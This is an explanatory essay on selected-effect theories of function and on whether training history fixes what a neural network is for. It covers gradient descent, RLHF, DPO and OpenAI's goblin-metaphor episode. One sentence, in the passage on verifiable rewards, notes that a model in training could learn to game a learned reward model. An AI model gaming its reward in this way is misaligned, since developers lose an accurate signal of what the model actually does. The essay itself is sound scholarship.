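# Selected-effect functions and whether training history fixes what a neural network is for

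## What a function is and how a neural network is trained

In one everyday sense, a thing's function is what it is for. The physician William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* cites this as a historical example of purposive talk about living things. Hardly anyone disputes Harvey's claim, but philosophers disagree about what makes it true, and the same disagreement arises for neural networks, the trained programs behind today's chatbots. Like a heart, a network has a history, but it also has makers and users, and these need not all point to the same purpose.

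Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a plausible title and the details "Carnegie Mellon University, 2002". DeepSeek's model gave a different title with Harvard and 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third with MIT and 2007. All three got both the title and the year wrong. Is a chatbot that does this broken, or is it doing what its makers built it to do?

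Both answers appear in the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information under "malfunctions", along with flawed code and misleading advice. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which makes a false answer look more like an expected result of the process than a failure of it. These positions conflict only once someone specifies what the chatbot is for.

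The word "function" also has a mathematical sense, which is easy to confuse with the purposive sense because people who work on computers use both. A mathematical function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Addition, for example, maps the pair (3, 4) to 7. A neural network also computes a mapping. In a language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, the input is the text so far and the output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. A network cannot make an error in this sense of "function". If it gives a high probability to the wrong dissertation title, that probability is the value of the mapping for that input. Even a damaged network computes a mapping, though a different one from before. Calling the answer an error requires a standard from outside the mapping, which the purposive sense of "function" might provide.

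### Three tests for a theory of function

Philosophers broadly agree on what a theory of purposive function must do. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the philosopher of biology Garson (2016) lists three requirements, which we can call the accident test, the existence test and the malfunction test.

To pass the accident test, a theory must separate functions from lucky side effects. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is a function. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, gives the example of a corkscrew wedged under a door during a party. It functions *as* a doorstop that evening, but corkscrews are not for keeping doors open. An effect isn't a function just because it is useful on one occasion. Similarly, a novelist who needs a convincing dissertation title could use ChatGPT's false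 answer, but that alone would not make inventing titles one of ChatGPT's functions.

Under the existence test, a theory of function should show how a trait's function can explain why the trait exists. When biologists proposed that a function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes. But deterring flies is an effect of stripes, and effects come after their causes, so it is unclear how this effect could explain why the stripes are there. The selected-effects theory resolves this by identifying a trait's function with the effect that past selection favoured. If the biologists are right, zebras have stripes today because earlier stripes deterred flies and selection favoured that effect.

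To pass the malfunction test, a theory of function must allow that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A broken arm cannot do what arms do, but we would naturally say that it still has its function and is failing to perform it.

Critics can more reasonably reject the existence test than the other two. Rubner asks a theory to pass only the accident and malfunction tests. Garson concedes that biologists do not always use "function" to explain why a part is there, and notes that theorists differ somewhat over the exact list of tests. The choice matters because requiring the existence test already partly commits one to a historical theory. A theory that defines a part's function by what the part now contributes to the whole may well distinguish functions from accidents, and perhaps allow for malfunction, but it does not explain how the part came to be there.

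Writers in this field often call functions "normative", which misleads newcomers because the word refers only to the malfunction test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Joe's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot secrete any. This doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. A land mine that fails to explode is malfunctioning, and everyone nearby is better off. Likewise, if a chatbot turned out to have the function of flattering its users, an honest answer might be a malfunction, but that wouldn't make it a worse answer.

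A thing can have a function it cannot perform. The usual explanation relies on the difference between a type, which is a kind of thing, and a token, which is a single instance of it. The vertebrate heart is a type, and the heart in one patient's chest is a token. On most theories, the function belongs primarily to the type. A particular heart that cannot pump is still a heart, so it still has the heart's function, which is why a doctor can call it defective.

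The types and tokens are less clear for a network. A company may run thousands of copies of one trained model at once, and those copies are plausibly tokens of a single type. If a memory fault corrupts one copy, it fails by comparison with the others, much as a diseased heart fails by comparison with healthy ones. But nothing suggests that the false answer about the dissertation came from a corrupted copy, and every sound copy would have had the same tendency to produce it. If that answer is a malfunction, the standard it falls short of must come from something other than the performance of the other copies, and the obvious candidate is the process that produced them all.

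### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, combines the results and passes the output on. Engineers choose the layout, and the weights then determine which mapping the network computes. There are far too many weights to set by hand. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Kalai and colleagues tried, has about 600 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The weights therefore start at random values, and training adjusts them.

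Language models work on text that software has cut into pieces. These pieces also go by the name of "tokens", which is unfortunate here, since they have nothing to do with the tokens of the previous paragraphs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The basic training task is to predict the next piece of text from the ones before it. With x₁, …, xₜ for the pieces so far, the network has to estimate

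P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

the probability of each candidate for the next piece, given everything that precedes it. After "The Earth revolves around the", to borrow the example in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones.

Training needs a single number for how badly the network is doing, and that number is the loss. For text prediction the standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece that in fact came next. If the network gave "sun" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1. If it gave "sun" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training software averages the loss over a batch of examples and then changes all the weights slightly so as to bring it down:

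w ← w − η∇L(w)

In this rule, called gradient descent, w is the list of all the network's weights and L(w) is the network's loss with those weights. The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list with one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small positive number that controls the size of the step. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old w. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

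A toy case with one weight shows the arithmetic. Let the loss be (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3, and let w start at 5. The loss is then 4 and the gradient, 2(w − 3), is also 4. With η = 0.1 the new weight is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, and the loss drops to 2.56. The next step starts from 4.6. Real training works the same way, but it repeats the step an enormous number of times, updates billions of weights at once, and adds refinements such as a separate step size for each weight. Each update depends only on a measurable quantity, the loss, and its slope, so truth or helpfulness can shape the weights only so far as the data and the loss reflect them.

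Developers apply this procedure in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses by far the most data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it involves billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of exam questions are also common on the internet.

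Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with more next-piece prediction, now on examples of instructions followed by good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers, each answer receives a score, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a reward, which training increases rather than decreases, so the update has the same form with the opposite sign.

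The scores can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the model's outputs, and developers typically fit a second model to those judgements and use it to produce the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it, replaces the second model with a programmatic check that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or, for code, runs it. This removes a component that a model in training could learn to game.

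People intervene throughout training. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A released model's training history, meaning the whole causal sequence that produced its weights, therefore includes human choices between versions as well as the random initial weights, the data, the objectives and the automatic updates.

### What training pushes on and what developers want

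Saying that the model in the dissertation case was "only doing what it was trained to do" conflates the training objective with developer intent. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Developer intent is what the makers want the model to do, which the objective may capture badly.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. Staff traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In training, OpenAI had used a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words,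 and found that this reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, helped by later training on text that earlier models had generated. The evidence for transfer is that goblin mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, and that the creature words appeared in the later training data. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence about the reward.

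The goblins were a success by the standard of the training objective, because they earned reward. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for them, and the company dropped the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Anyone who says that a model is doing what it was trained to do therefore needs to specify whether they mean what earned reward or what the developers wanted. If training fixes a network's purpose, it may fix one the developers never had in mind.

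### Where a purpose could come from

These questions also arise for anyone who explains a system by what it computes and why, an approach that goes back to the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982) held that a full understanding of an information-processing device has three levels, of which the most abstract, the computational level, covers "what the device does and why". His example is a supermarket cash register, which adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the rules of fair shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the bill shouldn't depend on the order of the goods or on sorting them into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, complain that philosophers have tended to neglect the "why" half, which is supposed to show that the computation suits the task. But identifying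 the task already assumes a purpose, since addition wouldn't help a cash register serve as a paperweight. A language model's task can seem obvious because, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, people specify a loss or a reward and tend to assume that they have thereby specified the problem the model is solving. That assumption already takes a side, because it treats the training objective as the source of the "why".

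Another candidate for what fixes a network's function is its training history as a whole. On this view, modelled on the selected-effects theory, the network and its parts are for whatever training favoured. This is appealing for the inner parts of a network, which no engineer designed one by one. But it needs an argument, because Garson offers the selected-effects theory as an account of biological functions and does not count it a failing if the theory doesn't cover artifacts.

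Or the purpose may come from people's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when we say a trackpad's function is to move the cursor, we may mean that its designer or user intended it to do that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to use a similar idea, since it defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. But the developer and the user can intend different things, a difficulty that the "or" in this definition obscures.

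Another option is to define a part's function by what it now contributes to the system that contains it, or to that system's goals, whatever its past. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends such an account for both organisms and artifacts, and counts it as an advantage that the account doesn't require knowing the selection history, which for brains is usually lost. This advantage is smaller for neural networks, because their developers can record every update.

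Finally, a neural network may have no purpose at all. Garson, in a later restatement of the theory, mentions that some philosophers reject any purposes or norms in nature. Someone who took the same view of networks would say that ChatGPT's answer about the dissertation was false and unwelcome, and that calling it a malfunction adds nothing.

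## How a history of selection gives a thing a function

The selected-effects theory grew out of a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, from a book Wright published three years later, the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

The second condition matters most. If honeybees have stingers because stingers protect the colony, then protecting the colony is what stingers are for. Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, and to make sense of a creationist's talk of functions as well as a Darwinian's. So the "because" can refer to any process by which a thing's effect helps explain why it is there.

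Wright's formula turned out to count too many effects as functions. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, recounts the counterexamples. In the best known, from Christopher Boorse, a hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out any scientist who comes to mend the hose, so the leak persists. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, so by Wright's formula, knocking them out is its function. Similarly, a stick lodged against a rock in a stream can have the function of creating a backwash, if the backwash pins it there. Wright eventually accepted a similar counterexample, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. Wright's amended formula requires the effect to be a "virtue", which for functions that come from natural selection means an adaptive effect.

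The first condition causes a different problem. Pumping is not a consequence of a heart that cannot pump, so the formula fails the malfunction test.

Karen Neander (1983) and Ruth Millikan (1984) independently gave a better answer, which requires a history of selection. On their account, an effect is a thing's function only if things of that kind did better than the available alternatives because they had that effect. This excludes the leaking hose, which did not outcompete any alternative. Philosophers disagree about how much of this was already in Wright. Godfrey-Smith treats much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea in *Functions* (1993). Millikan argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that her analysis and Wright's do not overlap at all, because Wright did not mean his "because" as a claim about past causes.

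### Proper functions and Normal conditions

Millikan calls the function a thing has because of its history its "proper function", where "proper" means "its own" rather than "correct". In the basic case, a thing has F as a proper function when it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. The earlier things must also have done F partly because of features that the copying passed on.

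A patient's ancestors had hearts whose chambers and valves helped them pump blood. Pumping kept those ancestors alive long enough to have children, who inherited the genes for building the same chambers and valves. The patient's heart therefore exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is its proper function.

Millikan calls a line of copies like this a reproductively established family. Membership depends on descent, so a defective heart still belongs. Resemblance to working hearts doesn't explain why a useless heart counts as a heart. Driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and Millikan thinks it absurd to ask exactly which features a broken can opener must share with working ones. A category's function also need not be something its typical members do. The typical mating display may well attract nobody, but displays are for attracting mates because their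 successes, however rare, explain why animals still perform them.

A thing also needs suitable surroundings to perform its function. A desk lamp that gives no light under water isn't necessarily broken. It is hard to define the "normal conditions" under which a thing should be expected to work. If they are the conditions in which it works properly, the account is circular. If they are the average conditions in the universe, they are almost empty space, close to absolute zero. If they are the average conditions for the species, then moving every mouse but one into outer space would make outer space normal for the mouse left behind, even though it would die there. If they are the best conditions, then a world without cats would count as normal for a mouse.

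Millikan concludes that Normal conditions, capitalized to mark the technical sense, have to be defined historically. They are roughly the circumstances earlier members of the family were in when the trait helped. They need not be common or still hold today.

*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a narrower definition, meant for physiology. The function of an organism's part is whatever parts of that type did to raise the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, where this led natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. (Inclusive fitness includes an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own offspring.) Millikan and Neander also disagree about what kind of definition they are giving. Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", which identifies what functions are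 regardless of what people have in mind when they talk about them. Neander defends the theory as an analysis of the concept of function that biologists use.

### Lapsed functions and the three tests

These definitions appeal to past selection but do not specify how far back it counts. The ancestors of penguins flew, yet flippers are not for flying. According to Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999), the human appendix evolved to house bacteria that break down cellulose, which our distant ancestors needed to digest and we do not. If selection at any time in the past is enough to give a thing a function, the appendix is still for digesting cellulose, and practically everyone's is malfunctioning.

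Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" version of the theory avoids this result by counting only recent selection. The appendix kept its old function while selection favoured it for helping to digest cellulose, and lost that function some time after that selection stopped. A trait can count as recently selected without spreading. Selection still maintains hearts that pump, for example, because few carriers of a mutation that ruins the heart live to pass it on.

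In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz points out that many traits with obvious functions may not have undergone the recent selection this version requires. There may have been no variants to select against, or selection may have kept the trait for some other effect. Schwartz proposes that continuing usefulness can take the place of recent selection. A trait that selection once favoured for an effect can then keep its function through a period without variation, as long as the effect is still useful.

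With the time limit in place, the theory can meet the accident, existence and malfunction tests. It passes the accident test because hearts spread by pumping blood, not by making a thumping noise, so the noise is not their function even though it is useful to doctors. It passes the existence test because the pumping of earlier hearts helps to explain why hearts exist today.

A thing can malfunction because its function depends on its past, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present state. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depend on the past. Heart disease can't take away a heart's function, just as illness can't stop someone from being a sibling.

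For Garson, the existence test requires only that a history of selection help explain why a trait's frequency in the population is above zero. For example, about 1% of male ruffs, a kind of bird, mimic females. Selection can maintain this form at a low frequency, and its unusual features have functions even though 99% of males lack them.

### Functions for things that never existed before

A brand-new item has no ancestors, so it cannot belong to a reproductively established family. Millikan argues that it can still get a function, called a derived proper function, from the device that made it. Roloff works through the standard example, a chameleon, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. The example assumes that chameleons change colour to hide, although Roloff mentions that they may also do it to signal to one another.

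Selection favoured the pigment-arranging mechanism in the chameleon's skin for producing whatever matches the surface underneath, rather than for producing green or brown in particular. Millikan calls this a relational function. If a chameleon sits on a patterned rug unlike anything its ancestors ever sat on, the relational function and the rug together give the mechanism a specific function, which is to produce a pattern matching that rug. The mechanism is supposed to hide the animal by producing a matching pattern, so the pattern's function is to hide the animal, even though the pattern is new in the history of chameleons.

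A new item produced by a mechanism gets only those of the mechanism's functions that lie further along the same causal chain. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that directs other bees to it. The mechanism behind the dance has the functions of producing a dance that matches the nectar's location, sending other bees there by means of the dance, and so bringing in nectar. If the nectar lies to the southeast, this dance has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced it before. If the mechanism also had an unrelated function, the dance would not inherit it.

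Items with derived functions can be defective too. Millikan notes that a device working in conditions that are not normal for it may produce something that cannot perform its function. A chameleon that turns the wrong colour has still produced a pattern whose function is to hide it. If production goes badly enough, the product has no function at all, but there is no sharp cutoff. Roloff requires the item to have come about in something close to the Normal way and leaves open how close, while Millikan accepts that partial failure in the producer creates borderline cases.

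Millikan also applies the theory to tools. On her account, people's intentions have proper functions, which match what the people intend. An inventor who sets out to build a can opener on a completely new principle has therefore built a can opener, even if it never opens a can. The inventor's purpose is one of the ways a history of selection gives new things their functions.

### Selection without copying

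Learning can also look like selection. An animal in a new situation may run, jump or pull a lever. If only the lever brings food, the animal pulls it more and more often and largely gives up the rest. Millikan treats each pull as a copy of earlier ones, and concludes that lever-pulling has the proper function of getting food. Garson agrees about the function but doubts that it requires copying. It may be more accurate to say that the animal kept one disposition and lost the others.

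The question matters more for synapses, the connections between neurons, because they clearly do not reproduce. In experiments that Wiesel and Hubel published in 1963, kittens grew up with one eye covered from birth. Within a few months, most neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the open eye, and uncovering the other eye did not restore its influence. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the usual number of neurons that respond to either eye. The experimenters inferred that synapses compete, with active ones driving out inactive ones.

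Garson's generalised selected-effects theory defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to the trait leaving more copies than its alternatives within a population (differential reproduction) or outlasting them without making copies (differential retention). For example, a synapse that survived because it carried signals from the open eye has the function of carrying those signals.

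The argument for this definition is that philosophers accept the traditional theory because it passes the three tests, and a theory that also counts retention passes them too. A neuroscientist can explain why a connection is there by citing what it did, and if the connection later stops carrying signals, it still has its function but is failing to perform it. Since the requirement of copying isn't needed to pass the tests, Garson sees no good reason to keep it. The argument has force only for someone who accepted the theory because of the tests. As Garson admits, a biologist who uses "function" to mean "what evolution by natural selection favoured" could reject the extension.

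The definition still excludes many things. The phrase "within a population" is meant to rule out cases such as hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach, which nobody thinks have functions. The definition also excludes some changes in the brain. Under Hebb's rule, a neuron that often activates another comes to activate it more easily. Garson holds that when this happens without competition between connections, it creates no new function and at most amplifies an old one.

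When several kinds of selection act on the same organism, they can set conflicting standards for whether a part is working properly. Garson suggests drug addiction as a possible example, in which a neural structure might be doing exactly what neural selection retained it for and still be dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection.

Millikan can reach most of the same functions by the derived route, since evolution presumably favoured the brain's capacity to rewire itself because it helped animals adapt. Garson finds this convoluted. Roloff replies that derived functions are not ad hoc, because if some mechanisms have the function of fitting their products to circumstances, it follows that the products have functions too. However, Millikan's route requires the producing device to already have a function, while Garson's requires there to have been competition among the items themselves,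 so an item could meet one requirement and not the other.

Garson intends the generalised theory, like the traditional one, to cover biological functions but not those of artifacts. The involvement of minds in selection is not the reason for excluding artifacts. In a later paper, Garson allows that some selection processes involve thought, as when animals choose their mates or people select among artifacts. The resulting function still depends on the history of selection, not on what anyone currently wants or values.

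### From functions to meaning

Philosophers of mind took up the theory to explain how beliefs and perceptions can be false if they are physical states of a brain. Teleosemantic theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on a function, usually a selected-effect function. That function must not itself depend on what somebody thinks or intends, or the explanation would be circular.

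Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. The calling monkey is the signal's producer and the responding monkey is its consumer. On Papineau's account, the consumer's response settles the meaning. Looking up is useful when there is an eagle, so the eagle call means that there is an eagle, even if monkeys also give it when they see fast clouds or low-flying aircraft.

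Suppose that a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B leads to E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements, in which case the signal is a state of its brain.

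This account allows for misrepresentation, because a producer can issue R when C does not hold. A call set off by a cloud still means that there is an eagle, so it is false. The error would be hard to explain if a call meant whatever tends to cause it, because the call would then mean "eagle or cloud or aircraft" and be true every time.

A signal can have a function even if it is usually false. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that vervets are so cautious that most of their eagle calls are false alarms. A false alarm only makes the others glance upwards, whereas a monkey may die if an eagle is missed, so selection could well favour such a tendency. The calls would still be for warning of eagles, just as sperm are for fertilising eggs although nearly all die without doing so. Misrepresentation therefore need not involve malfunction. When a monkey calls at a cloud, there may be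 nothing wrong with the monkey, and the call fails to do its job because there is no eagle.

A false representation also doesn't become true when it happens to lead to success. Suppose a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It gets water, but not in the way beliefs about streams normally help animals drink, by leading them to a stream with water in it. So C has to be the condition that success depends on when things go in the Normal way. Philosophers have long disputed how precisely this determines content, usually by asking whether a frog that snaps at flies represents flies or merely small dark moving things.

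### Finches and the existence test

In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues challenge the claim that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. They argue that it does so only under restrictive assumptions about how evolution works, above all that the selective environment stays uniform, so that the better variant simply spreads. Often the environment changes as a trait spreads, because the trait's value depends on how many other organisms have it.

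One of their cases is an Australian finch with two forms. Red-headed birds have more testosterone and compete aggressively for nesting holes. Black-headed birds are less aggressive and lose more of these contests, but they raise larger broods. The two forms persist together at a ratio of about one red to three black. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, sets out the simple model behind the example, the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Doves share. Two Hawks fight, and since the loser pays a cost C, each can expect (V − C)/2. If a fraction p of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are

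Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C. With V = 1 and C = 4, for instance, the population settles at one quarter Hawks. When only a tenth are Hawks, a Hawk averages 0.75 and a Dove 0.45, so Hawks increase. When half are Hawks, a Hawk averages −0.25 and a Dove 0.25, so Hawks decrease.

The selected-effect function of high testosterone in the red-headed finches is presumably to win contests over nesting holes. That function alone does not explain why a quarter of the finches have the trait, because it leaves out the fact that aggression stops being an advantage once it is common. The trait would have had the same function if red-headed birds had driven out the black-headed ones altogether, though its history would have been very different.

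Okasha accepts that the function is only part of the explanation, but replies that this is always so. Even in the simplest case, a full explanation would also include the trait's genetic basis and the alternatives on which selection acted. The function is still indispensable, since nobody could understand why aggressive finches persist without knowing that aggression wins them nesting holes. Talk of purpose has a scientific basis as long as the history determines the function, even if we can't work out the history from the function.

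This reply seems right about the finches, but it weakens a common argument for the theory. Defenders have often presented the theory as the only one on which a function explains why a trait exists, whereas on Okasha's version a function only contributes to the explanation. Christie and colleagues regard that as giving up the theory's main advantage over its rivals. They add that their problem cases are especially likely in the evolution of representations, which is where teleosemantics depends on the theory. Okasha also thinks some cases are harder than theirs. If a population never settles into a stable equilibrium, its members may not be well adapted to one another at all, which makes it much less clear that their traits have functions.

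### Whether biologists need the history

Critics have also objected that biologists can identify functions without appealing to history. Harvey identified the function of the heart more than two centuries before Darwin published the theory of natural selection. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson quotes several philosophers who observe that claims about function in biochemistry, anatomy and much of neuroscience make no apparent reference to selection. His own example is a 2015 study of butterfly eyespots, in which the biologists wanted only to show how eyespots help butterflies survive now, by drawing attacks away from vital organs.

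Millikan replies that Harvey could be right about the heart's function without knowing what functions are, just as people could talk about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O. This does less to explain why biologists who know about natural selection so often ignore it. According to Garson, Neander answers that they rely on it without mentioning it. Individual bodies vary enormously, and physiologists cannot describe each one, so they describe a body in which every part functions normally. Neander argues that selection gives the best account of what "normally" means here. *Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander 2017) adds that selected functions can help in this way to explain how a body works, even though they have no causal influence on its workings.

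Neander's argument shows that physiologists need some standard of normal functioning. It does not quite show that the standard comes from selection, because physiologists might be able to use a statistical one. The main evidence against a statistical standard comes from traits that usually fail to perform their function, such as Millikan's example of unsuccessful mating displays, and it is doubtful how much of physiology involves such traits.

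Garson, Neander and Millikan all accept that biologists use "function" in more than one way. Sometimes they mean a causal-role function, which is what a part contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of history. A stretch of DNA can have a causal-role function in the cell even if selection never favoured it for anything. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, announced that over 80% of the genome was functional, when many biologists thought that most of it was junk. Critics accused the project of confusing causal-role functions with selected-effect functions, and its defenders answered that molecular biology needs both concepts.

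## The view that training gives a network its functions

A neural network has no ancestors that survived and reproduced, so the argument that it has selected-effect functions starts from learning. Millikan and Garson agree that an animal's lever-pulling can acquire, through learning, the function of getting food. In 2018 Nicholas Shea worked this idea into a general account of where functions come from, and several philosophers have since applied it to machines.

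Shea's account concerns "task functions", which are outcomes that a system has the function of bringing about. An outcome qualifies if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and external conditions, and if there is a suitable explanation of why the system produces it. The explanation can be that the outcome helped the system's ancestors to reproduce, that it helped the system learn to produce it, or, for an organism, that it keeps the organism alive. It can also be that someone deliberately designed the system to produce the outcome. For example, a rat might find the food in a maze from any corner. If finding food on earlier runs taught the rat its present routes, learning has "stabilised" that outcome, and finding the food is a task function of the rat.

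Shea uses task functions to decide which of a system's outputs count as successes. A rat running a maze wears down the floor on every run, but nothing stabilised that outcome, so a rat that left the floor intact would not have failed at anything.

Wright's formula wrongly gives a function to the leak in a gas hose. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Shea lists the processes that can give something a function instead of looking for a better single test. The leak has no function on this account because hoses neither evolve nor learn, and nobody designed this one to leak. Shea includes learning because in nature, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly. Only the clause about staying alive is limited to organisms, so a machine that learns from feedback can have task functions too.

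Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that the training of language models meets the requirement for a selective, evolution-like process. They treat it as artificial selection, as when breeders choose which animals will reproduce. In the philosopher Rosa Cao's version of the comparison, the training objective takes the place of fitness, and gradient descent takes the place of differential reproduction or retention. Critics dispute whether gradient descent is similar enough to selection to give a network functions. Even if it is, it remains unclear which functions those would be and whether they would have anything to do with the world outside the network's data.

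### Two conditions for being about the world

The most detailed answer comes from a debate about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything in themselves, rather than only to the people who read them. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters after another without ever learning what any of them stands for. A language model that has only ever received text seems to be in the same position. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final journal version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it need not be.

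On their view, an internal state of a network is about something in the world if

- it carries information about that thing, and
- a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

Something can carry information without having the function of carrying it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they are for recording it. So although the argument is about meaning, it depends mostly on a claim about function.

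Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the information condition indirectly. People write about what they have seen and done, so their text carries information about it. For example, the order of clauses in a story tends to follow the order of events. Like language models, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think and talk about it because their words connect to it through a chain of other people. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more cautious, because people constantly use words for things that are absent, past or fictional. Someone who writes "coconut", for instance, is usually nowhere near one. This makes the information noisy, but it hardly shows that there is none.

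Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next piece of text. An ultimate function is something broader that the model achieves by predicting text, such as describing the world accurately. In Millikan's example, a bee dance has the function of bringing in nectar only because selection favoured dances that did so. Likewise, a network has the ultimate function of describing the world accurately only if accuracy affected its training.

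### Training for factual accuracy

Accuracy can make a difference most directly in post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that can already follow instructions. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else. The developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. If the judges chose A over B, the loss for that pair is

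−log σ( β [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as A becomes more probable and B becomes less probable.

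Suppose a network is trained to favour true answers over false ones, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" over "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Each update strengthens whatever inside the network favours the true answer. If an internal state carries information about which cities are capitals, and this information helps the network favour true answers, the state persists because of the information it carries. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, carrying that information has then become the state's function. The standard of success also lies outside language, because a fact about Australia makes the Canberra answer correct.

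The model does not have to be reliable to have such a function. It may still invent facts fairly often, just as vervets' eagle calls can have the function of warning of eagles even if most are false alarms. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness can create functions of the same kind, since whether advice helps or harms someone also depends on more than words.

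Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that whether a language model's words are about anything should depend so heavily on fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure that isn't why the models are so impressive. If their words are about anything, surely that should be due to the stage in which they learned nearly everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive an output is and whether it means anything are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have meaningful internal states. This seems right, and it fits the selected-effects theory, which never required selection to have built a trait from nothing. The ancestors of penguins had wings for flying, and later selection for swimming gave the same limbs a new function. Fine-tuning could likewise give a new function to a state that first arose because it helped to predict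 text.

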